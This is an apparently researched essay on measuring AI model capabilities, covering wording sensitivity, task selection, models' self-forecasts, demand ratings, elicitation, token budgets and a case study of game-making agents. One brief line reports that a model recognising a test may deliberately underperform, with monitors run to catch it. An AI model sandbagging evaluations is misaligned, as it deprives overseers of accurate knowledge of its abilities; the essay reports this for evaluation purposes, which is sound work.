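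Even a single instance can be worded in several ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways that imitate hurried typing. For example, a question asking for the latest census population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". They divided each agent's accuracy on the rewrites by its accuracy on the originals. Princeton reports ratios from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent succeeded about a quarter less often on the rewrites.

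Part of that loss may come from the rewrites and the scoring rather than the agents. Some rewrites change the problem. One version of the Eiffel Tower question asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Scoring may also exaggerate the effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from crude scoring rules, and shrank when a language model judged the answers instead. Several models lost much more on GAIA, which requires a near-exact match with a reference answer, than on τ-bench, which checks the final state of a database. The difference in scoring could explain that gap. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the customer service tasks in τ-bench leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong, and their data are consistent with both.

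Tests that run the finished code avoid the scoring problem. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) kept the request the same and rewrote the surrounding program without changing its behavior, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. Agents attempted both versions of 54 tasks repeatedly, because a single failure after a rewrite could be chance. Success fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. A small set of tasks accounted for most of the drop, so the exact form of the code hardly matters for most tasks but can decide the result for a few. An agent's robustness also depends on the harness. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one harness and the most fragile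 in another.

### Whether so many conditions make the question empty

The question "can the model do it?" may seem empty when there are eight conditions to choose, because almost any model could do almost anything given enough attempts, hints and leniency.

But once someone has fixed the conditions, anyone can find out whether the model can do the task by running it, and others can repeat the runs. Fixed conditions also make claims easier to compare. A model that meets a 99% threshold also meets a 50% one, and success from the ticket alone is a stronger result than success with an engineer's hints. When two testers disagree, they can look through the template for the line on which they differ. In Willison's weekend with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, that line would have been the task itself, because Sonnet got only the work left after Opus.

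The objection has more force against very narrow claims. A result for one ticket, in one wording, is weak evidence about next week's ticket. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, so that a single failure is only an observation. A tester should hold constant what users will keep the same, such as the harness and the budget, and vary the rest. For the job queue, that could mean testing the model on 30 tickets from the project's backlog, each phrased by three different colleagues. The claim would then be that the model succeeds at least 80% of the time on nine tickets in ten, whoever writes them.

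## Choosing which tasks to try when human difficulty is a poor guide

Testing the claim about the job queue required 30 tickets from the project's backlog, but a backlog may hold hundreds, so the tester has to choose which to use. If the model closes all 30 every time, the tester learns only that the model's limit lies somewhere beyond them. Thirty tickets that the model can never close would be just as uninformative.

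A formula from exam design shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In it, the model has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d on the same scale, and the chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)). This chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100% for easier tasks. Under these assumptions, the information that one attempt gives about a is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.0475 when it is 95% and 0.0099 when it is 99%. To estimate a equally well, a tester therefore needs about five times as many attempts at tasks with a 95% chance of success as at tasks with a 50% chance, and about 25 times as many at tasks with a 99% chance.

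Finding the boundary takes the fewest attempts when the tester picks tasks whose results are most uncertain. A tester who cares about a 95% threshold still has to run tasks at that level, which takes more attempts. To pick the most uncertain tasks, the tester has to guess where the boundary lies before there are any results. The guess can come from people, the model's own forecasts, or features of the tasks.

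### What people expect a model to do

People usually choose which tasks to try with a language model by how hard each would be for a person. This works well with colleagues, since someone who can prepare a company's accounts can nearly always add up a restaurant bill. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes Andrej Karpathy's observation that human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy was contrasting people with language models, whose abilities do not follow this pattern.

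The best-known experiment used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half got a product-development job in 18 parts, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and drafting a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some training in prompting it.

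On the product job, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts, worked 25.1% faster and wrote answers that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI gave the right recommendation, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had the training. Taking the two GPT-4 groups together, that is 19 percentage points fewer correct answers. (The training may not have made things worse, since the difference between those two groups could be chance.)

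The spreadsheet in the brand case looked complete, but GPT-4 missed details in the interviews that changed the conclusion, and nothing in its output warned the consultants. Graders who had not seen the correct solution rated recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive than those written without it, even when comparing only wrong recommendations. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the errors to over-reliance rather than ignorance, which is consistent with 84.5% of the control group answering correctly.

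The experiment can't show how often ordinary consulting work falls outside a model's reach, because it included only one such task, which the researchers chose for that reason. They adjusted and pretested both tasks several times until each was on the intended side of the boundary, so even they located the boundary by trying tasks on the model. The experiment also measured people working with GPT-4, so it gives no success rate for the model alone.

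Two studies from 2024 looked more directly at the inference from one task to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations of a model after seeing how it answered a question. People did this in consistent ways, but the models did not match their expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a stronger model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Lexin Zhou and others in *Nature*, found that success fell as tasks got harder for people, so human difficulty was some guide. But no model in the study had a range of easy tasks on which it made no errors.

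Those models are now old. The best evidence for current ones comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of tasks that are easy to explain, need no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. In one task, the model must count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task comes in four versions that differ in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly. When they tried each version four times, they got all 16 answers right on an average of 85.8% of the tasks.

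If every prompt had a 97% chance of success, 16 correct answers in a row would happen only 61% of the time. So the failures must be concentrated in a minority of tasks, and a tester can hope to find them.

These figures overstate how often easy tasks defeat a current model, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of several earlier models had failed. Their data also show that people misjudge what other people find easy. The researchers had judged all 315 original tasks easy to solve, but on 64 of them fewer than three out of four human testers gave the expected answer. Even on the tasks they kept, individual testers were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try.

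Known weak spots also go out of date. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses people noticed in 2024 and early 2025 had gone by April 2026. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, a newsletter article by one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, says hard mathematics was "famously outside the frontier until recently". Metz also describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. A list of tasks that models are supposed to fail is a good source of candidates, but somebody has to rerun it on each new model.

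### Asking the model

A tester could also ask the model whether it can do a task, which takes little compute. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in one attempt, without first solving it, and separately had it write the code.

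Every model was overconfident: its average forecast was higher than the share of tasks it solved. For choosing tasks, though, it matters more whether the forecasts rank the tasks correctly. The usual measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it failed, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every solved task had a higher forecast than every failed one.

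Suppose a model forecasts 90% and 70% for two tasks it then solves, and 80% and 60% for two it fails. The solved task has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs of a solved and a failed task (the exception is 70% against 80%), so AUROC is 0.75. The average forecast is 75% and the success rate is 50%, so the model is overconfident by 25 points. Subtracting 25 points from every forecast would remove the overconfidence and leave AUROC unchanged. Overconfidence is therefore easier to deal with than a bad ordering, because a tester can estimate this correction from a few dozen results, and no such correction will fix the ordering.

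Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did better than chance at ordering the tasks. Newer and larger models were not generally better at it, except among the Claude models.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which ones it could solve.

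A model that accepts every contract makes no use of its confidence ranking. Suppose each success earns $1, each failure loses $1, and five of the ten contracts on offer are solvable. Accepting all ten earns nothing, but if the model takes only the five it is most confident about and four succeed, it makes $3 with the same forecasts. A tester can likewise ignore the percentages and look at which tasks rank highest and lowest.

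However, the contracts were an easy case because they left out the borderline tasks that a tester most wants to find. They came from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. For two newer models, the researchers replaced the tasks that no longer fit their group. In both experiments, they also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, since a model that reasons can solve a short task in full before giving its "forecast".

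The third experiment did not have that problem. It used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks take many steps, and ten models made a new forecast after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ordered the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the rest.

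Newer models have not clearly solved this. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming jobs. Before any attempt, an agent could read the project's files but not run or change anything, and then estimated the chance of success. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. AUROC was 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for Claude and GPT both reach down to about 0.5, so even these two may have done no better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not.

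Consulting several models did not help either. All three agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Waiting for the finished code also did not help. After reviewing a proposed solution, agents ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly less accurately than before the attempt, though the differences were within the margin of error. In one case, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success before the attempt and identified a real gap in its knowledge of the browser software involved. The forecast rose to 82% after the agent saw plausible code, but the code failed.

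*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports somewhat smaller overestimates. On two sets of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Qwen's forecast seems to reflect how doable the task looks rather than what Qwen can do. Because Suvarna and colleagues used different tasks and prompts from Kaddour and colleagues, the smaller overestimates are not evidence of progress between the two studies.

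A model's behavior may indicate whether it will succeed better than the percentage it states. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models of different sizes could answer science questions directly or first search for outside help. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on the questions they went on to get wrong. The classifier described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues applied to models' internal states, predicted success with very few errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model can apparently have useful information about its chances of success that its stated forecast doesn't reflect.

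An AUROC of 0.64 is good enough for a first sort, but not for leaving any tasks out. A tester with 300 tickets might take a few from the top of the model's ordering, a few from the bottom and most from the middle. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds that a score pooled over many tasks and steps mixes real foresight with differences in difficulty and in how far along the attempt is. A model can get a respectable AUROC by separating trivial tasks from impossible ones and still be useless for ranking the tickets in between.

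### Rating what a task demands

People and models tend to judge a task as a whole, but an alternative is to break its difficulty into parts. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) that rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for kinds of knowledge, and two are for things that make a task harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with worked examples for every level.

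In a well-known puzzle from psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question about which conclusion follows from premises such as "all A are B" and "some B are C" might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds. A person might find the two about equally hard, but a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

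A language model rated 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on 18 demands, following written rubrics, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings. To profile a model, they run it on these questions and plot how its success changes as each demand rises. This gives 18 estimates of the model's ability, on the same scales as the demands.

Predicting whether a model will complete a task then means comparing its abilities with the task's demands one by one. In an example by Zhou and colleagues with four abilities instead of 18, a model has the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but the task requires level 4 of the second and the model is at level 2, so the model is predicted to fail. Comparing averages would have led to a prediction of success, since the model's abilities average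 2.25 and the task's demands average 1.25.

Real jobs can also fail because of one missing part. One Useful Thing describes a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 reviews of medical research in two days, which would have taken people an estimated 12 years. It screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases. These are simple errands compared with the intellectual work the model did, and the first explanation to consider is a limit in the harness.

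For the final forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the demand ratings instead of comparing the lists by hand. In tests with 15 models, it predicted success on individual questions better than predictors that used only the text. Its advantage was largest on kinds of task and whole benchmarks that it had not seen in training, which is what a tester with a new task needs. That makes demand ratings the most promising of these guides, but the evidence comes from text questions and from models of early 2025 or before. A rating for understanding other minds will not help predict whether a model can handle a question about coffee mugs in a photograph, and the method may not work as well for an agent that runs for hours.

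The two scales for extra difficulty are useful even to someone who doesn't use the rest of the system. One is atypicality, or how unusual a question is. A model may solve a familiar question because something very similar was in its training data. The other is volume, or how long a task is. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. An exercise with ten additions is therefore harder to pass, though it requires no more skill at arithmetic. A tester who makes tasks harder by making them longer may mistake a model's inconsistency for a lack of mathematical ability.

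### Why a model's abilities are uneven

A good explanation of jaggedness would also help predict where the gaps are. The most common explanation is about training, specifically reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct results. Metz explains that this works well in mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong and code passes or fails its tests, but less well in creative writing or philosophy. Karpathy likewise argued, in a 2025 post that Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, that models "spike" in ability near the domains where a computer can check the answers.

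Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation, so a tester can't simply start with hard tasks where answers are checkable and easy ones where they are not. The number of mugs without steam in a picture is as checkable as a sum, yet visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, which partly explains the high share. In the consultant experiment, GPT-4 helped with slogans and shoe ideas, which have no right answer, but led people astray on a case that had one, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. That was in 2023, when this kind of training probably mattered less, so the explanation may suit recent models better.

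People who test models also prefer tasks with checkable answers, because they need a way to grade the answers. On tasks whose answers are hard to check, both the training signal and the evidence about ability are weak, so a model may be better or worse at them than anyone has noticed.

Another explanation for models' weaknesses is that the internet contains comparatively little about what happens in the physical world, as Metz notes. One Useful Thing stresses that models do not permanently learn from new tasks. It also says that developers work hardest on whatever is holding their products back, so a weakness can persist for years and then disappear in a single release. These explanations suggest tasks to try, but they don't predict the results.

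*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, it subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation of human scores. The result is how far the model is above or below people, capped (at 3, for example) so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the rest. These numbers form the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. The index is zero if the model is equally far above people at every task, or equally far below them.

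Their worked example compares two generations of Google's Gemini on two tests:

| Model | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model scores higher on both tests, and its profile is smoother. Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration of the method, but it also shows how fragile the index can be. With two tests, the index is half the difference between the scores. The mathematics test has 15 questions, of which Gemini 3 Pro already answered 14.25 on average, so that score had little room to rise, while the puzzle score had plenty. The models are also compared with experts on the mathematics test but with ordinary people on the puzzles.

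The profile is more useful than the index for choosing tasks. Someone testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on a job that involves both calculation and diagrams is better off starting with difficult calculations and simple diagrams. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may increase jaggedness, but they don't test this.

### Why one number can still describe many models

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single component accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores among dozens of openly available models. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same tendency to place models on one scale. This may seem to count against the view that ability is jagged, since it suggests that ability is mostly one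 thing.

The two findings are compatible because one compares models with each other and the other compares models with people. Suppose a weak model can do task A, a middling one can do A and B, and a strong one can do A, B and C. You could then work out which of these tasks each model can do from a single number. But B might be an olympiad problem and C the coffee mugs, which most people would find easier. A general factor means that models differ mainly in how far they have got along a common order of tasks, which need not be the order people would put them in. Jaggedness, as Morris and colleagues define it, is a departure from the human pattern, and all models may depart from it in much the same way.

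This means that a tester can use other models' results to decide the order in which to try tasks. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, there were 193 Python tasks that every model failed. If each model had failed its own random selection of tasks, there would have been very few that all of them failed. Similarly, every agent failed some of the small bug fixes described earlier, and every agent completed others. The length of a fix was a poor predictor of whether agents would fail it, but one agent's results would have been a good predictor of the next agent's.

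The common order is only approximate, and an average over whole benchmarks hides exceptions within them. The order also doesn't show how much a new model has improved. At least one earlier model had failed each prompt in *Humanity's First Exam*, but the best current models got nearly all of them right. So a tester should begin with tasks that the previous model sometimes failed, though the new model may now complete them reliably.

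### Building a set of tasks

In the earlier lease example, the tester expects the new model to find all eleven changed clauses in an 80-page lease with three amendments, and wants to know where it starts to fail. To make the task harder, the tester spreads the same eleven changes over more amendments and keeps the page count the same. If the document also grew longer and had more changed clauses, a failure could be due to either the extra amendments or the extra volume.

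Next comes the search for a bracket, a pair of versions with the point of failure between them. The tester begins at the best guess and makes the task much harder until the model mostly fails, then tries a version in between. Invented results for five attempts at each version might look like this, in the order of testing:

| Amendments | Fully correct attempts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 | 1 of 5 |
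| 6 | 4 of 5 |
| 1 | 5 of 5 |

After 20 attempts, the search has narrowed to between six and ten amendments. Going up one amendment at a time would have used most of the attempts on versions that the model nearly always gets right. Five attempts at a version are too few to measure its success rate precisely, but enough to decide whether to try more or fewer amendments next. If the model gets a version right 90% of the time, it would succeed in two or fewer of five attempts only about 1% of the time.

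The tester includes the version with one amendment, even though the model had already managed three, because this kind of search relies on success falling steadily as the demand rises, which is not guaranteed with language models. If the model had failed with one amendment and succeeded with three, the tester would have to read the failed attempts before doing anything else, because the cause may be a gap in the model's abilities or a fault in the task. Faults are common even in carefully made tasks. Kelly and colleagues had 251 sets of easy prompts that human testers could solve, and a final audit removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.

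The tester then returns to three amendments and varies something else. Instead of "clause 14.2 is replaced", an amendment might refer to "the provisions on service charges", leaving the model to work out which clauses those are. A later amendment might cancel part of an earlier one, or the lease might be a scan with handwritten changes in the margin. If the model handles six typed amendments but fails on a scan with one, it has a limit that adding more typed amendments would not have revealed. The tester can use demand ratings to choose what to vary and the model's own forecasts to choose where to start, as long as the tester also tries some versions that the model predicts it will fail.

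Each limit deserves a few close variants, with other names, dates and clause numbers, in case the model stumbled over an accident of wording.

Varying one demand at a time can miss failures that occur only when demands combine. A model might handle a lease with six amendments or one with vague references, but fail on a lease with both. Testing every combination is impractical, because four demands at five levels each make 625 versions. The easiest remedy is to add real documents, such as ten leases drawn at random from the firm's files. These will contain the combinations that occur in practice, in roughly the right proportions, including some that nobody would have thought to write.

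## Getting a fair attempt before recording a failure

Suppose the tester runs the ten leases from the firm's files, and the model misses a changed clause in three of them. One of those scans may lack a page, another run may have used up its budget halfway through, and in the third the harness may have given the model only part of the document. The tester has to rule out causes like these before recording the three failures as limits of the model.

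A single success can show that a model can do a task, but a single failure can't show that it cannot. "Can" usually means that the model can complete the task under at least one practical set of conditions, and one success proves that if the model did the work rather than finding the answer somewhere. "Cannot" usually means that no reasonable request, harness or budget would help, and a failed attempt has tried only one combination of these. This asymmetry disappears under one fixed set of conditions c, where a success shows only that the probability of success p(t, m, c) is above zero, and a failure shows only that it is below one.

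Willison told an audience in September 2026 that the only way to find the limits of the technology is to "keep on pushing them until they don't work". But a failed attempt may not mark a limit. Checking whether it does requires elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and computing budget to get the model's best performance.

### Ruling out other causes

A model may fail because it lacks a fact that any employee would know. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same material to a competent person who is new to the job, asking what is missing, then adding it and rerunning the task. Even one small piece of information can matter a lot. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was right.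 In the others, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A single correct submission counted as success in both cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with the feedback and 9.3 without it.

Such feedback is also a form of help, so the higher figure applies only where something, such as a test program, can report the model's errors to it. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the feedback made no significant difference, perhaps because the model can run its own work and see the results.

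When a model fails a task, people often blame the harness, which can be checked by rerunning the failed tasks in a harness of a different design. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) did this for whole sets of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR had been using two general harnesses: ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Sceptics expected commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex to do much better. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%.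 Neither difference was statistically significant.

A famous harness is therefore not necessarily better for unattended work. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check in as the agent works. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. But an average over many tasks is little evidence of how a harness affects one task. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A harness that returned the solution for more work might have saved that attempt, just as the Anthropic engineer's testing agent helped to produce a game whose controls worked.

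METR also found that its own scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. It found the fault by reading the transcripts of tasks on which the new harness had done much worse than the old one. That is a good place to start, but it would miss a fault that affects both harnesses equally. Running a known correct answer through the whole system catches some of those faults.

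Refusals are easier to spot if somebody reads the output and not only the score. Willison describes Claude Fable 5 as a "defanged" version of Claude Mythos that blocks its users from doing security work. A tester who scored Fable 5 on breaking into a practice network might record repeated failures. Yet McFadyen and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses for such tests. The tester should count refusals separately and try a harmless task that needs the same skill. A refusal is as useless as a failure to a company that wants security work done, but it doesn't show what the underlying model could do if the block were removed.

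A model that recognises a test may also underperform deliberately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes automated monitors that METR runs to catch this.

### Too small a budget

The best-measured cause of misleading failures is the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recorded what each model could do as the limit was raised step by step. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short security exercises only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. One of the simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

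Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first and makes the model look bad at long work. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the length of security tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. Still, a tester who had stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have placed the boundary far too low.

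A budget curve plots the share of tasks solved against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the model would probably have solved more tasks with a slightly higher limit. The score is then a lower bound on the share of tasks the model can solve, and the tester has not found an upper bound.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the token budgets that published tests usually allow with much larger ones. Because the increases vary widely, the last column of the table gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated by dividing the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor of increase.

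| Benchmark | Usual and larger budget, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

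The gain on Terminal-Bench looks negligible because the budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, it is nearly as large as the gain on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two extra problems per model. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large produced almost no gain.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If y is the score in percentage points, the remaining rate of growth is

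g = (y at the limit − y at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

and a value below 1 point per tenfold increase counts as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success is worth 0.2 points. One late success in 500 runs therefore leaves the curve on a plateau, and two mean that it is still rising. The rule is a useful guide, but a verdict that hangs on a single run needs more runs behind it.

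A rising curve doesn't guarantee that a larger budget will help. METR worried that the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not flattened by 8 million tokens, so it reran the tests with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. The agents could see how many tokens they had left, and an agent that paces itself may finish near the limit, whatever the limit is.

A flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because a cap on turns, a time-out or a poor way of summarising earlier work can also flatten it. McFadyen and colleagues' curves also cannot fall, because each run keeps credit for its best answer. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who takes the last answer could do worse with a larger budget.

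### The game that was not fun

In the same September talk, Willison reassured his audience that designing a fun game still seemed to be a human pursuit. Within weeks, Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out only three days before the talk, had made one for him. His notes on the games, however, make it harder to conclude that the new model had crossed the boundary.

| Game (2026) | Model | What the request said about fun | Working time | Willison's verdict |
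|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Drones, version 1 (July) | Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | Not stated | Not any fun |
| Raccoon Heist (August) | Claude Fable 5 | "Make sure the game is fun" | Not stated | Boring and too easy |
| Raccoon Heist (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | The same | 52 minutes | Much better, but soon dull |
| Battle Drones, version 3 (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Only "gameplay better" | Not stated | Quickly bored |
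| Battle Drones, version 4 (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 | "Make it a LOT more fun" | 12 hours | Deeply entertaining |
| Tree Appreciator (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 | "both fun and beautiful" | 3 hours 7 minutes | Quite compelling |

A new model was not enough by itself. Willison (2026), in *Battle Drones*, recalls that Opus 5.5 had already written version 3 of this strategy game, in response to a request for better graphics, new units and more varied terrain. It looked like a real game and he got bored with it. After telling someone over dinner that agents could not make a compelling game, he decided to give them "a proper chance to prove me wrong". He told the same model that the game wasn't fun enough yet, and version 4 was the result. (It had a head start, because it built on everything in version 3.)

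Asking for fun was not enough either. In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) asked for a fun and slightly surprising game, but in the one Fable 5 produced, the player could collect everything and then had to wait for dawn. However, Fable 5 had to start from nothing, and Willison never told it that the result was dull. It tested the game carefully, but the tests he describes checked whether things worked, such as whether a guard dog chased the raccoon when it came close. By contrast, Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours trying out new features and rebalancing the play for version 4 of Battle Drones.

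That leaves the budget, and the two games he liked best did come from long runs. But neither request mentions a length of time, so it is unclear whether the model kept going because of the request or on its own. If an older model would have worked just as long when told that the game wasn't fun enough, the persistence came from the request. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a developer who compared Fable 5 with an Opus model on making a game wrote that "Opus phoned in the playtest; Fable played the game." This is one informal comparison, but Fable 5 could evidently test a game more thoroughly than the dull raccoon game suggests.

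The model, the request and the extra hours probably all mattered. Opus 5.5 made Tree Appreciator, a game of spotting differences between two trees, from a single request, while Fable 5 failed with a similar instruction. This suggests that the model mattered, although a spot-the-difference game is easier to design than a heist game. The contrast between versions 3 and 4 suggests that the request and the extra hours mattered too. The October success shows that Opus 5.5 can make a game that Willison enjoys, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5 could have done so in July.

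A tester can find out by giving the older models the same request and budget. Willison published version 3, so every run can start from a copy of it. The tester would try Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 with both the October request for a "massively" improved game and the request for more fun, giving each request a small budget in some runs and a large one in others. Each of the eight combinations needs several runs in the same harness.

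To compare an older and a newer model at making a game, the tester should match their budgets in tokens or dollars, because a faster model gets more done in 12 hours. If a model stops early, the harness should prompt it to keep testing and improving the game until the budget is gone. Otherwise the older model might quit after 40 minutes without using its full budget. Once the games are finished, people who don't know which model made each one would play and rate them all.

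If Fable 5 makes fun games with the new request and the large budget, Willison's September claim was already wrong about a model he had been using since the summer. If only Opus 5.5 does, the model made the difference. If Fable 5 succeeds only when the harness keeps prompting it to continue, then Opus 5.5 improved by being more persistent, and Fable 5 users could have had much of the benefit by asking again.

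Someone short of money could begin with Fable 5, the request for more fun and the large budget, since that combination is the most informative. GPT-6 Astra would be worth adding. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) has the impression that GPT-6 Astra has a weaker sense of fun than Opus 5.5, though he says he hasn't studied this exhaustively.

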